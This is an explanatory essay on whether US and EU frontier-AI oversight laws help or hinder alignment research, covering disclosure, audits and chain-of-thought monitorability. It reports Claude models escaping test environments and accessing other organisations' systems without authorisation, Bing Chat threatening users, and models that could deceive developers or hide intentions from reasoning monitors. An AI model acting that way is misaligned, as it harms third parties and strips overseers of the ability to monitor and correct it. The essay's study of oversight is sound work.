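# Does Regulatory Oversight of Frontier AI Help or Hinder Technical Alignment Research?

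## What regulatory oversight and alignment progress mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train these models, and governments have begun to require them to disclose how they manage risk, report incidents and, in one American state, admit auditors. These requirements are examples of regulatory oversight, the legal means by which a public authority learns about, checks or restricts the development and use of frontier models. Alignment research is the technical effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Legislators wrote the American rules mainly with catastrophes in mind, and people who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about whether the rules also speed up or slow down alignment research.

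Alignment, in the narrow sense, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Infosecurity Magazine's 2026 article *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases, reported by Anthropic itself, in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments (the closed settings in which a developer tests a model) and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar testing incidents. Part of the fault lies with an environment that fails to contain the model, and a model that mistakes a real server for part of the test has made a factual error, which is different from having a bad goal. These incidents are still failures of alignment in the narrow sense, because the testers intended the models to act only inside the environment.

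Value alignment also raises the question of whose values a system should serve, and which ones. Suppose a user had wanted the intrusions. A model that carried them out would have followed its user's intention perfectly, but the owner of the server, who is neither designer nor user, would still have a complaint. Making models better at following instructions would not resolve that complaint.

The word "oversight" also has a technical meaning unrelated to government. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising models that outperform their supervisors. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once a model writes programs or proofs that its raters cannot check, training starts to reward whatever looks right. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before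 a human judge, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer unaided. The two meanings overlap in legislation. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which are largely the developer's own. The law therefore requires companies to report on how they handle a technical problem that researchers have not solved in general.

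### Forms of oversight, from disclosure to limits on training

Forms of regulatory oversight differ in how far they reach into a company, and public disclosure reaches least far. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Anyone can read these documents, including alignment researchers, but they contain only what the company has chosen to describe, minus redactions. The statute permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The company must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

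Confidential reporting reveals more than public disclosure, but to fewer people. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of frontier models, including models the public may never have heard of. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents". The act exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the public will get an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents. The act also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, which gives the state information that the company hasn't edited.

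One type of critical safety incident is an alignment failure by definition. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The other types all involve death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An escape from a test that hurt nobody and did modest damage would therefore go unreported unless the model had also deceived its developer in this way.

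Access for evaluators lets someone other than the developer examine the model itself. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers are asked to provide a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). How much evaluators learn depends on the depth of the access as well as its length. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and may show that a model lies but not why. White-box access also covers the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it runs). Much alignment research needs white-box access. SB 53 grants evaluators neither kind, though large developers must state how far third-party evaluators were involved.

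An external audit examines a developer's claims or its compliance with the rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually cited as SB 315, contains the most detailed version so far. Each year a large developer must retain an auditor that has experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must provide all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The audit covers procedure, so a developer could follow its framework fully and pass even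 if nobody understands its model's goals. Assurance about the model, meaning justified confidence that it has a stated property, requires evidence about the model itself.

Under a licensing system, nobody may train or release a model until an authority approves. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead requires registration, with a fee. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the section gives officials no express power to refuse it because a model is unsafe. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

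Limits on training are the most far-reaching form of oversight. A legislature could cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid further training once a model shows some dangerous capability. California, New York and Illinois do neither. The computing-power thresholds in their laws determine who has legal duties but don't limit how large a model anyone can train.

Ranking these forms of oversight by how much they intrude on the developer is convenient but a poor guide to how useful they are to researchers. Any alignment researcher can read a published test result, but perhaps only a couple of officials will see a licensing file. The argument that visibility keeps research options open depends on this difference in access.

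### The laws as of December 2026

Four laws, in force or enacted, place the main duties on frontier developers in the European Union and the United States.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Incident reports | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers of such models; more for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content. Systemic risk: evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, cybersecurity | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
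| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more for those with revenue above $500 million | Published framework, transparency reports, confidential summaries of internal-use risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2027 |
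| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and an annual independent audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

The second column gives each threshold as a number of arithmetic operations performed in training. The three American statutes count operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers models that the American statutes don't.

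The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) states its duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers can follow it to show compliance or show compliance by other means. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and requires signatories to always assess certain risks, including loss of control, which is closely related to alignment. The Commission also has powers that no American state has taken. It can evaluate a model itself, demand access to do so, and, as a last resort, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market.

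The American statutes are similar because their drafters copied from one another. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled substantially on the other two. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. Accounts of the act from 2025 therefore describe a superseded text. The amended version gives rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services, whose new office may add reporting requirements.

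In Illinois, the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections take effect in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois and New York require incident reports within 72 hours, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes is considerably shorter than California's 15 days. The deadline matters to anyone hoping to learn from the reports while the model involved is still current.

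In all three states, the developer writes the framework. In California and New York, a developer that breaks its framework violates the statute and faces a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

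A few clauses concern research directly. In California and New York, giving a third party a frontier model primarily for development or evaluation does not count as "deployment," so it does not trigger a transparency report. Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended partly to foster research that benefits the public. This is aid rather than oversight, and it takes effect only if the legislature appropriates the money.

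Congress could still displace much of this. In its original form, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill of July 2026, would stop states from adding their own substantive duties for AI developers on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with a Republican colleague, released an outline under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outline would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author had not signed on to the outline. The other main federal attempts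 to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of them is a statute.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not belong in the table, though it resembles the four entries there. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that these work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. On paper this goes beyond SB 53, which requires no audit. The accord is also more explicit about alignment. Its text, quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point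 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment". The duties in the California and New York statutes never use the word "alignment" in that sense.

The president signed the accord, but for now it is self-regulation, with no consequences for a company that does less than it promised. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so each signatory can choose who examines it and how. The companies agreed to meet regularly on standards, and the text allows that legislators may one day write its steps into law.

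### What counts as help or hindrance

Alignment progress can mean better methods, such as a training procedure that makes models less likely to deceive. It can also mean better measurement, such as a test that catches deception earlier tests missed, or wider adoption of methods that already work. One can improve without the others. For example, a reporting duty might push every developer towards the same test, which would raise adoption but leave fewer people to invent a better one.

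A rule helps alignment methods, measurement or adoption if progress in that area is greater at some later date than it would have been without the rule, and hinders if it is smaller. We can observe progress with the rule or without it, but not both. Comparing research before and after a law is a poor substitute, because alignment research also grows or shrinks for reasons unrelated to the law, and companies adjust to a law before it takes effect.

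According to the legislature's findings in SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though some of the reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Crediting the law with every framework that a developer now publishes would therefore overstate its effect. That effect is the difference between what developers publish under the law and what they would have published voluntarily, which may be small for a company that already published conscientiously and large for one that did not. It also includes whatever the law prevents, such as a company quietly dropping a practice it had once advertised.

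Whether a rule helps alignment progress in this sense is a separate question from whether the rule is good overall. A law that slowed alignment research by a tenth and the growth of dangerous capabilities by half would count as a hindrance, but many alignment researchers would support it.

Security rules can also reduce expected harm while slowing alignment research. A strict rule could require the weights of every frontier model to stay on isolated machines that only a dozen vetted employees could use. Theft would become much harder, so fewer attackers could strip out a model's safeguards and use it in an attack, and the expected harm would fall. But university groups that study the internals of frontier models would lose access, and most of the developer's own alignment researchers would have to wait for theirs, so methods that depend on white-box work would arrive later. A duty to publish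 all weights would have the opposite effect, giving white-box access to every alignment researcher and every attacker. SB 53 imposes neither rule. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, and leaves them free to authorise whichever researchers they like.

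## The argument that mandated visibility keeps alignment options open

Before anyone knows which alignment methods will work, developers of frontier models make some decisions that are hard to reverse. If the law required developers to reveal those decisions early, someone might be able to change them while that was still easy. This is an argument from option value, the worth of keeping a choice available until more is known. Option value requires uncertainty and some irreversibility. If researchers already knew the right method, developers could adopt it now, and if developers could easily undo every choice, letting them choose badly for a while would do little harm.

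### From regulatory visibility to radical optionality

Most of the people who developed this argument were thinking about regulators. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that officials who do not understand frontier AI may regulate the wrong things, choose ineffective tools or cause unintended harm. They said a government could gain visibility, meaning reliable knowledge of what goes on inside a developer, by setting up a voluntary disclosure scheme, requiring reports by law, auditing companies directly or through third parties, and protecting whistleblowers. They thought governments could consider starting on this immediately, but that only the riskiest activities would warrant licensing.

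*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made a more concrete proposal, an official database of large AI models. Developers of the largest models would have to give a secure government office a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Nobody could lawfully use an unregistered model, so customers would have a reason to check that a model was registered. The model and its data files would stay with the developer. The plan added no safety standards for now. It was meant to let governments "act if and when systemic effects are discovered".

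*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, sets out how a registry would work. The registry would hold eleven kinds of information, including the computing power used in training, a high-level description of the architecture and the results of evaluations. Developers would register a model before deploying it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The proposal leaves out licensing and mandatory standards because McKernon and her co-authors considered safety testing too immature for a regulator to enforce with confidence.

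By 2025 people were arguing about how much evidence of harm a government should have before it acts. California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that waiting for evidence before regulating can keep people from collecting it. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is process. They argued that poor scientific understanding can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing knowledge. They listed fifteen "evidence-seeking" process policies, such as model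 registration, third-party risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The United States had almost none of these in force when they wrote in February 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since enacted versions of several.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turned the idea into a general strategy in which governments avoid overregulating now and build up the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions: that AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that a technology of such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that institutions capable of providing it take years to build. They therefore recommend a long list of preparations, starting with reporting and transparency requirements,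 then audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, security standards for model weights, and faster hiring. They also oppose any federal law that would cancel state AI laws without replacing them, because Congress passes so little legislation that it would probably never reverse the mistake.

The "radical" part concerns spending. Winter and Bullock would have governments commit "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to keeping options open. They would support a measure that had only a 5% chance of improving the transition to such AI and would otherwise achieve nothing. Nearly every measure meets that standard, so it doesn't help governments choose between them, and measures compete for expert staff even when money is unlimited. Winter and Bullock report that the UK's AI Security Institute treats recruiting researchers from frontier developers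 as a key measure of its own performance. Some of the people a regulator would most like to hire could otherwise be working on alignment, though they may well continue that work at an institute with its own research programme.

### From options for governments to options for alignment

These proposals mostly defend options for governments. *Radical Optionality* (2026), the Institute for Law & AI's announcement of Winter and Bullock's essay, gives the aim as "preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions". A government has an option in this sense when it has legal powers, informed officials and time to use them. For alignment researchers, keeping options open means that methods they may develop later would still work on the systems in use by then. A government could hold every power on Winter and Bullock's list and order safer training, but if all the leading developers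 had moved to designs that no alignment method could inspect, nobody would know how to carry out the order.

Readable reasoning is the clearest example of a technical option. Current frontier models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language, known as a chain of thought. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an observer who sees a worrying intention in those steps can stop the model before it acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included employees of rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a "new and fragile opportunity".

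Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explicitly link visibility to technical options. They want developers to report five indicators of monitorability, which is how far a model's written reasoning lets an observer predict or detect what it does. They argue that models could otherwise drift towards hidden reasoning with no outward sign until monitoring failed, and that the reports would warn researchers and policymakers while there was still time to respond.

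Put generally, the argument needs five premises:

1. Some development choices foreclose alignment methods that might otherwise work later.
2. Developers will not reliably reveal those choices of their own accord.
3. A legal duty to disclose would reveal them in time.
4. Someone who learns of them can act, and will.
5. The duty costs alignment research little compared with what it preserves.

### A worked example

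Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose a new alignment method has a 0.3 chance of arriving in a few years, and would be worth 100 units of alignment progress if developers could still use it. A design choice now under way would rule it out. A disclosure rule reveals the threat in time with probability 0.6, and once people know of it, someone prevents the loss with probability 0.5. The expected value of the option that the rule preserves is

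0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 9.

If the rule takes away 4 units, say in researchers' time, alignment gains 5 on balance. If the chance of action then falls to 0.1, perhaps because the office that receives the reports has no staff who understand them, the option is worth only 1.8 and alignment loses 2.2 on balance, although the rule reveals as much as before. With the other numbers fixed, the rule helps alignment on balance only if the chance of action exceeds 4/18, or about 0.22.

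The calculation holds only if nobody would have learned of the threat without the rule. If there were a 0.4 probability that developers would have disclosed it voluntarily and in time, the rule would add only 0.2 to the chance of a timely warning. Its value would drop to 3, which is too little to outweigh its drawbacks. The 100-unit figure also depends on the lost method being irreplaceable. If researchers had an even chance of finding an equally good substitute, the option would be worth 4.5 and the rule's value would barely match its drawbacks. Because the factors multiply, the argument fails if any one premise is very unlikely to be true, even when the evidence for the others is strong.

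### Which choices are hard to reverse

According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, developers could lose readable reasoning in at least two ways. They could train models to produce reasoning that looks nice, which may teach a model to hide a bad intention without giving it up. Or they could adopt architectures that do more of the reasoning in internal states that never become words. Competition may push developers towards such architectures because, as Davies and Bearman note, a model that doesn't have to put its thoughts into language could be more efficient and more capable. Developers might even lose readable reasoning without making a decision that anyone could report. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitorability may be fragile under new training procedures or data, or simply as systems scale.

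The loss would be partial. A developer that had switched to an opaque architecture could switch back, though it would give up the efficiency it had gained and perhaps its place in the market. Researchers might also recover some visibility into the opaque system. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests using a separate AI system to translate internal activations, or reasoning in a private code, back into readable form. The paper presents this only as a possibility, so the prospect of translation reduces the value of keeping the option open but does not eliminate it.

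Deleting training records is much harder to reverse. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A later method might compare successive checkpoints to find out when a model acquired a bad tendency, then search the training data from that period for the cause. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) says that a good explanation of a misbehaviour should cover the training conditions behind it, and suggests that investigators might consult records of the model's attempts during training. Once a developer has deleted such files, it could only repeat the training, which would be very expensive and might well produce a different model.

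The registry proposals do little to support this argument. Hadfield and colleagues' registry would record that a model existed without preserving any of it. Anderljung and colleagues advise regulators to collect only information they clearly need and to set data-retention policies, because a leak could help hostile actors. That is sound advice for a government office, but a record that seems useless today may be gone by the time somebody finds a use for it. Requiring developers to keep checkpoints in their own secure storage would serve both preservation and security better than a central archive.

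Values built into widely used systems are harder to classify. Casper and colleagues quote earlier work observing that a handful of countries conceive and develop most AI technologies, which then embed those countries' values. If researchers later find a fairer way to decide what values a model should have, a developer can still apply it to any model that it runs on its own servers. Businesses and users who depend on the old behaviour may resist, but that difficulty is more political than technical. But copies outside the developer's control, such as openly released or stolen weights, will be improved only if whoever holds them wants the change.

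### Whether the law would reveal them in time

Microsoft's Bing Chat, launched in February 2023, supports the claim that developers will not reliably explain their decisions. It sometimes took on hostile and deceptive personas and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues point out, never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it, which alignment researchers would have liked to read. Casper and colleagues also describe a legal incentive to write down as little as possible. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting known dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may later obtain the documents and use them in court. A duty to document risks would weaken that incentive, because a missing document would then be a legal problem too.

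Developers do disclose some things voluntarily. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported difficulties in monitoring the reasoning of their newest models. Davies and Bearman audited the three companies' disclosures against their five indicators and found that each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. Most of the results came from private tests that outsiders could not easily repeat. Outsiders' access to the models' reasoning also varies by company. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers customers a setting that returns a model's raw reasoning, while OpenAI returns only summaries. Google shows the full reasoning in its own console but sends only a cryptographic signature to customers' programs.

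Voluntary disclosure is weakest on design choices. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, journalists reported that the model used a "looped" architecture, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Anyone hoping to keep the next model from becoming harder to monitor would need to know what caused the change.

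A legal duty could fill this gap, but most proposed duties would come too late. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before they deploy it, but developers choose the architecture and pay for the training long before then. To save effort, developers could also keep full entries for only the most capable models in each family, so a prototype that looks unpromising but contains an important design change might never appear in the registry.

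Redwood Research proposes earlier disclosure. Companies would report regularly, perhaps every six months, on all their general-purpose internal models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months before. This would include research prototypes, because a company can abandon an architecture more easily before it has built products on it. The reports would show roughly how "opaque serial depth" is distributed across these models, which is roughly how many steps of computation a model can chain together before it has to produce something readable. Ideally, they would also give the largest value among models in real use and the values for a few representative models. An outside body could check the figures without seeing the architectures, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. The scheme seems workable, but such a requirement would cover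 research that companies guard closely. In the worked example, it would raise the 0.6 and probably the cost.

Values are hard to disclose for a different reason. Developers may not know which ones they have built in. They can usually train a model to stop making openly harmful statements about a group of people, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which subtler associations survived the training. One of their fifteen policies would have developers document how they intend a model to behave, which would leave out whatever it learned unintentionally. Whether testers find the rest depends partly on their background. Western debates about fairness often centre on race and gender, so a Western team might never test how a model treats people of different castes in India, whereas an Indian researcher would probably begin there. Public disclosure is therefore more useful for values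 than a confidential file, because it lets a wider range of people look for what the developer missed.

### Whether anyone would act

Astra is the closest thing to a test of the claim that visibility leads to action. OpenAI acknowledged the model's "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and drew criticism, including questions from a US senator, but still released it in September 2026. Outsiders were warned, yet a widely used model became less readable. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. One case can't establish much, and nobody knows whether the criticism will change how OpenAI designs its next model.

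Rival developers and alignment researchers could also act on such a warning. Developers might each be willing to keep reasoning readable but hesitate to accept the drawbacks alone. Davies and Bearman argue that if all disclosed the same indicators, each would have some assurance that the others were not quietly defecting. This would work only if the companies believed one another's figures, so it depends on outside verification. Alignment researchers could begin work on substitutes, such as the translation methods mentioned above, without waiting for a regulator, although many would need access to the models.

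Officials are less able to act. California, New York and Illinois have no limits on training to enforce, so an official there who learned of a damaging design choice could do little beyond trying to persuade the developer. The European Commission could restrict or withdraw a model over its architecture, but it would need a strong case that the architecture is dangerous.

The chance of action also depends on what the warning concerns. Preserving a checkpoint only requires a developer to keep some files, which one instruction from a manager could achieve. Preserving readable reasoning may require the developer to give up a better product. Changing the values in a popular system requires agreement about which values should replace them, and a regulator with full information would still lack that agreement. Training records therefore make a stronger case for intervention than the other two examples,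 on both the chance of action and irreversibility, even though readable reasoning gets far more attention.

### Whether the cost is small

Winter and Bullock illustrate how light reporting can be with a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They describe it as requiring about five companies to send the bureau one email every few months. That understates the work, since each email would have contained safety test results and details of the measures protecting model weights. But the companies were mostly running such tests already, and none objected to the basic idea when the bureau asked for comments. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about registration, where a badly set threshold means that some companies fill in forms not intended for them.

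These estimates come from advocates of the rules and cover burdens on companies in general. The worked example needs an estimate of the alignment progress lost, which depends on whether the people who write the reports would otherwise be doing alignment research. This premise is also in tension with the one about timing, because a short entry filed just before deployment takes little work but reveals little about choices that are hard to reverse. Companies have reason to resist disclosures that would reveal more. Redwood Research accepts that its scheme would involve sharing some intellectual property, and Davies and Bearman acknowledge that competitors could use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models.

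### Objections and replies

Officials who receive new powers may look for occasions to use them. Winter and Bullock call this the problem of giving the government a hammer. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that powers to gather information are hard to abuse. Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise there will be no abuse. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but in the same passage they list what it could later make possible, including licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off switches. Casper and colleagues give a better reply. They accept that process rules may lead to stricter ones, but argue that this would happen because people found the information persuasive, and that it would be odd to protect a democracy from learning about the products it uses.

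That answers the objection as a point about democracy, but visibility also raises a separate concern for alignment. A government that knows how a company trains its models is better able to demand that the company train them differently, and its reasons might have nothing to do with safety. Winter and Bullock discuss a dispute in which the US Department of War, in their view, appeared to be abusing wartime powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The measures officials had taken or threatened included forcing a company to modify a model. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their recommendations for this reason. Reporting duties are much milder than emergency powers, but a government could use the two together to dictate a model's values, which would close an option that visibility was supposed to keep open.

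Reporting burdens also tend to grow. In 2023, for example, Hadfield and her co-authors proposed a registry that would collect four kinds of information. Fourteen months later McKernon and colleagues, an overlapping group, asked for eleven, while recommending that registries be minimal. Each addition had a reason, but McKernon and colleagues themselves warn that frequent or detailed reports could slow development and overwhelm the office that receives them. They propose excluding any item that does not clearly serve one of the registry's purposes. Another remedy is to let one document satisfy several laws. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard for reporting risks from internal use under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice. A common standard reduces duplication but does not stop legislators from adding requirements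 to all three.

A different group of critics accepts the need for oversight but doubts that government should provide it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He points to legal definitions based on the scale of a model's training, many of which didn't account for models that gain much of their ability from later training in reasoning. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The competing bodies could try different methods of checking, which is attractive while nobody knows which methods work.

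Winter and Bullock agree that private governance has a large role, but reply that someone must license and supervise the private bodies, and that a group of companies has no legal means of forcing a defector to comply. The second point matters for keeping models' reasoning readable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers' own choices could easily destroy the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and, "all else equal", avoid training reasoning to look nice. That condition fails when a less readable design performs better. Ball's scheme offers a stronger incentive than a recommendation does, but its legal protection concerns misuse by customers. A developer tempted by an opaque architecture could decline certification, keep the architecture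 and accept the lawsuits.

The remaining objection is that information nobody can use has no value. Winter and Bullock concede much of this. They think American states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports securely or do much with them, and would leave such reports to the federal government. They also say that both the US and the EU are struggling to hire the experts they need. They reply that agencies learn to use information by receiving it, so an agency that waits until the need is undeniable will start without experience. Academics and civil society can also analyse published information when officials cannot. These are good points, but neither shows that someone who understood a report could change what a developer does. In the worked example, the rule fails because effective action is lacking.

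One way to make action more likely is to decide in advance what a given disclosure will trigger. Redwood Research wants each company to publish a policy stating which architectures it regards as a threat to monitorability, what evidence would show that such an architecture is safe to monitor after all, and how it will trade performance against monitorability. Winter and Bullock favour "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs. A legislature could combine the two, for example by requiring an independent review whenever a new model's opaque serial depth rises past a set level. If that raised the chance of action from 0.1 to 0.3, the option in the example would be worth 5.4 instead of 1.8, which would cover the original cost of 4 and leave up to 1.4 for the reviews.

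## The argument that oversight assures little without better alignment methods

The case for mandatory disclosure and testing assumes that people can learn something true about a model from the results. Sceptics reply that nobody has good methods for predicting how a model will behave in conditions where it hasn't been tested. If they are right, a regulator can check that a developer did the required testing and reporting, but can't check whether its conclusions about the model are correct.

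### Assurance about procedure and assurance about the model

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and the certificates cover model development. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) explain in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that an auditor who grants one has checked whether management processes exist. Stricter audits are possible. The paper summarises work by Brundage and colleagues, who define four levels of assurance, from "limited" to "very high". From the second level upwards, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff. They would learn far more about how a company works, but they would have no better methods than the company for reading a model's goals.

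The audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose is limited by how little the industry understands about why models behave as they do. AI now writes at least three-quarters of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and people increasingly approve work they haven't read. An independent auditor would therefore pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop. The staff would need to understand the design thoroughly, but they would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because hardly anyone in the industry can. Regulators already test what nuclear operators know, but those operators run machines whose principles engineers understand well.

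Assurance about procedure is still worth having, because a developer that skips its tests has no evidence about its model. The sceptics question what can be concluded when a developer runs the tests properly and the model passes.

### Why passing the available tests proves little

The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This duty can be only as strong as the state of the art. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical research they relied on, and found that many of the necessary tools were underdeveloped or did not exist. A wide range of risks had no evaluations, and researchers were unsure whether the existing evaluations measured what they were supposed to.

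Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) made a similar case in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They asked whether experts agree on an engineering solution that would let companies comply with a proposed rule. A legislature could require developers to watermark AI-written text, for example, but experts dispute whether this can be done reliably. Rules that ignore such limits risk becoming "window dressing", or doing harm. Neither group concluded that governments should leave AI alone. Reuel and colleagues wanted more research on the missing tools and more technical staff in government, partly because they feared that badly designed disclosure or approval rules would burden AI research without making products safe.

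Researchers have written many more tests since 2024, but some limits of testing don't depend on the number of tests. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first result alone would have made the model seem nearly harmless in this respect.

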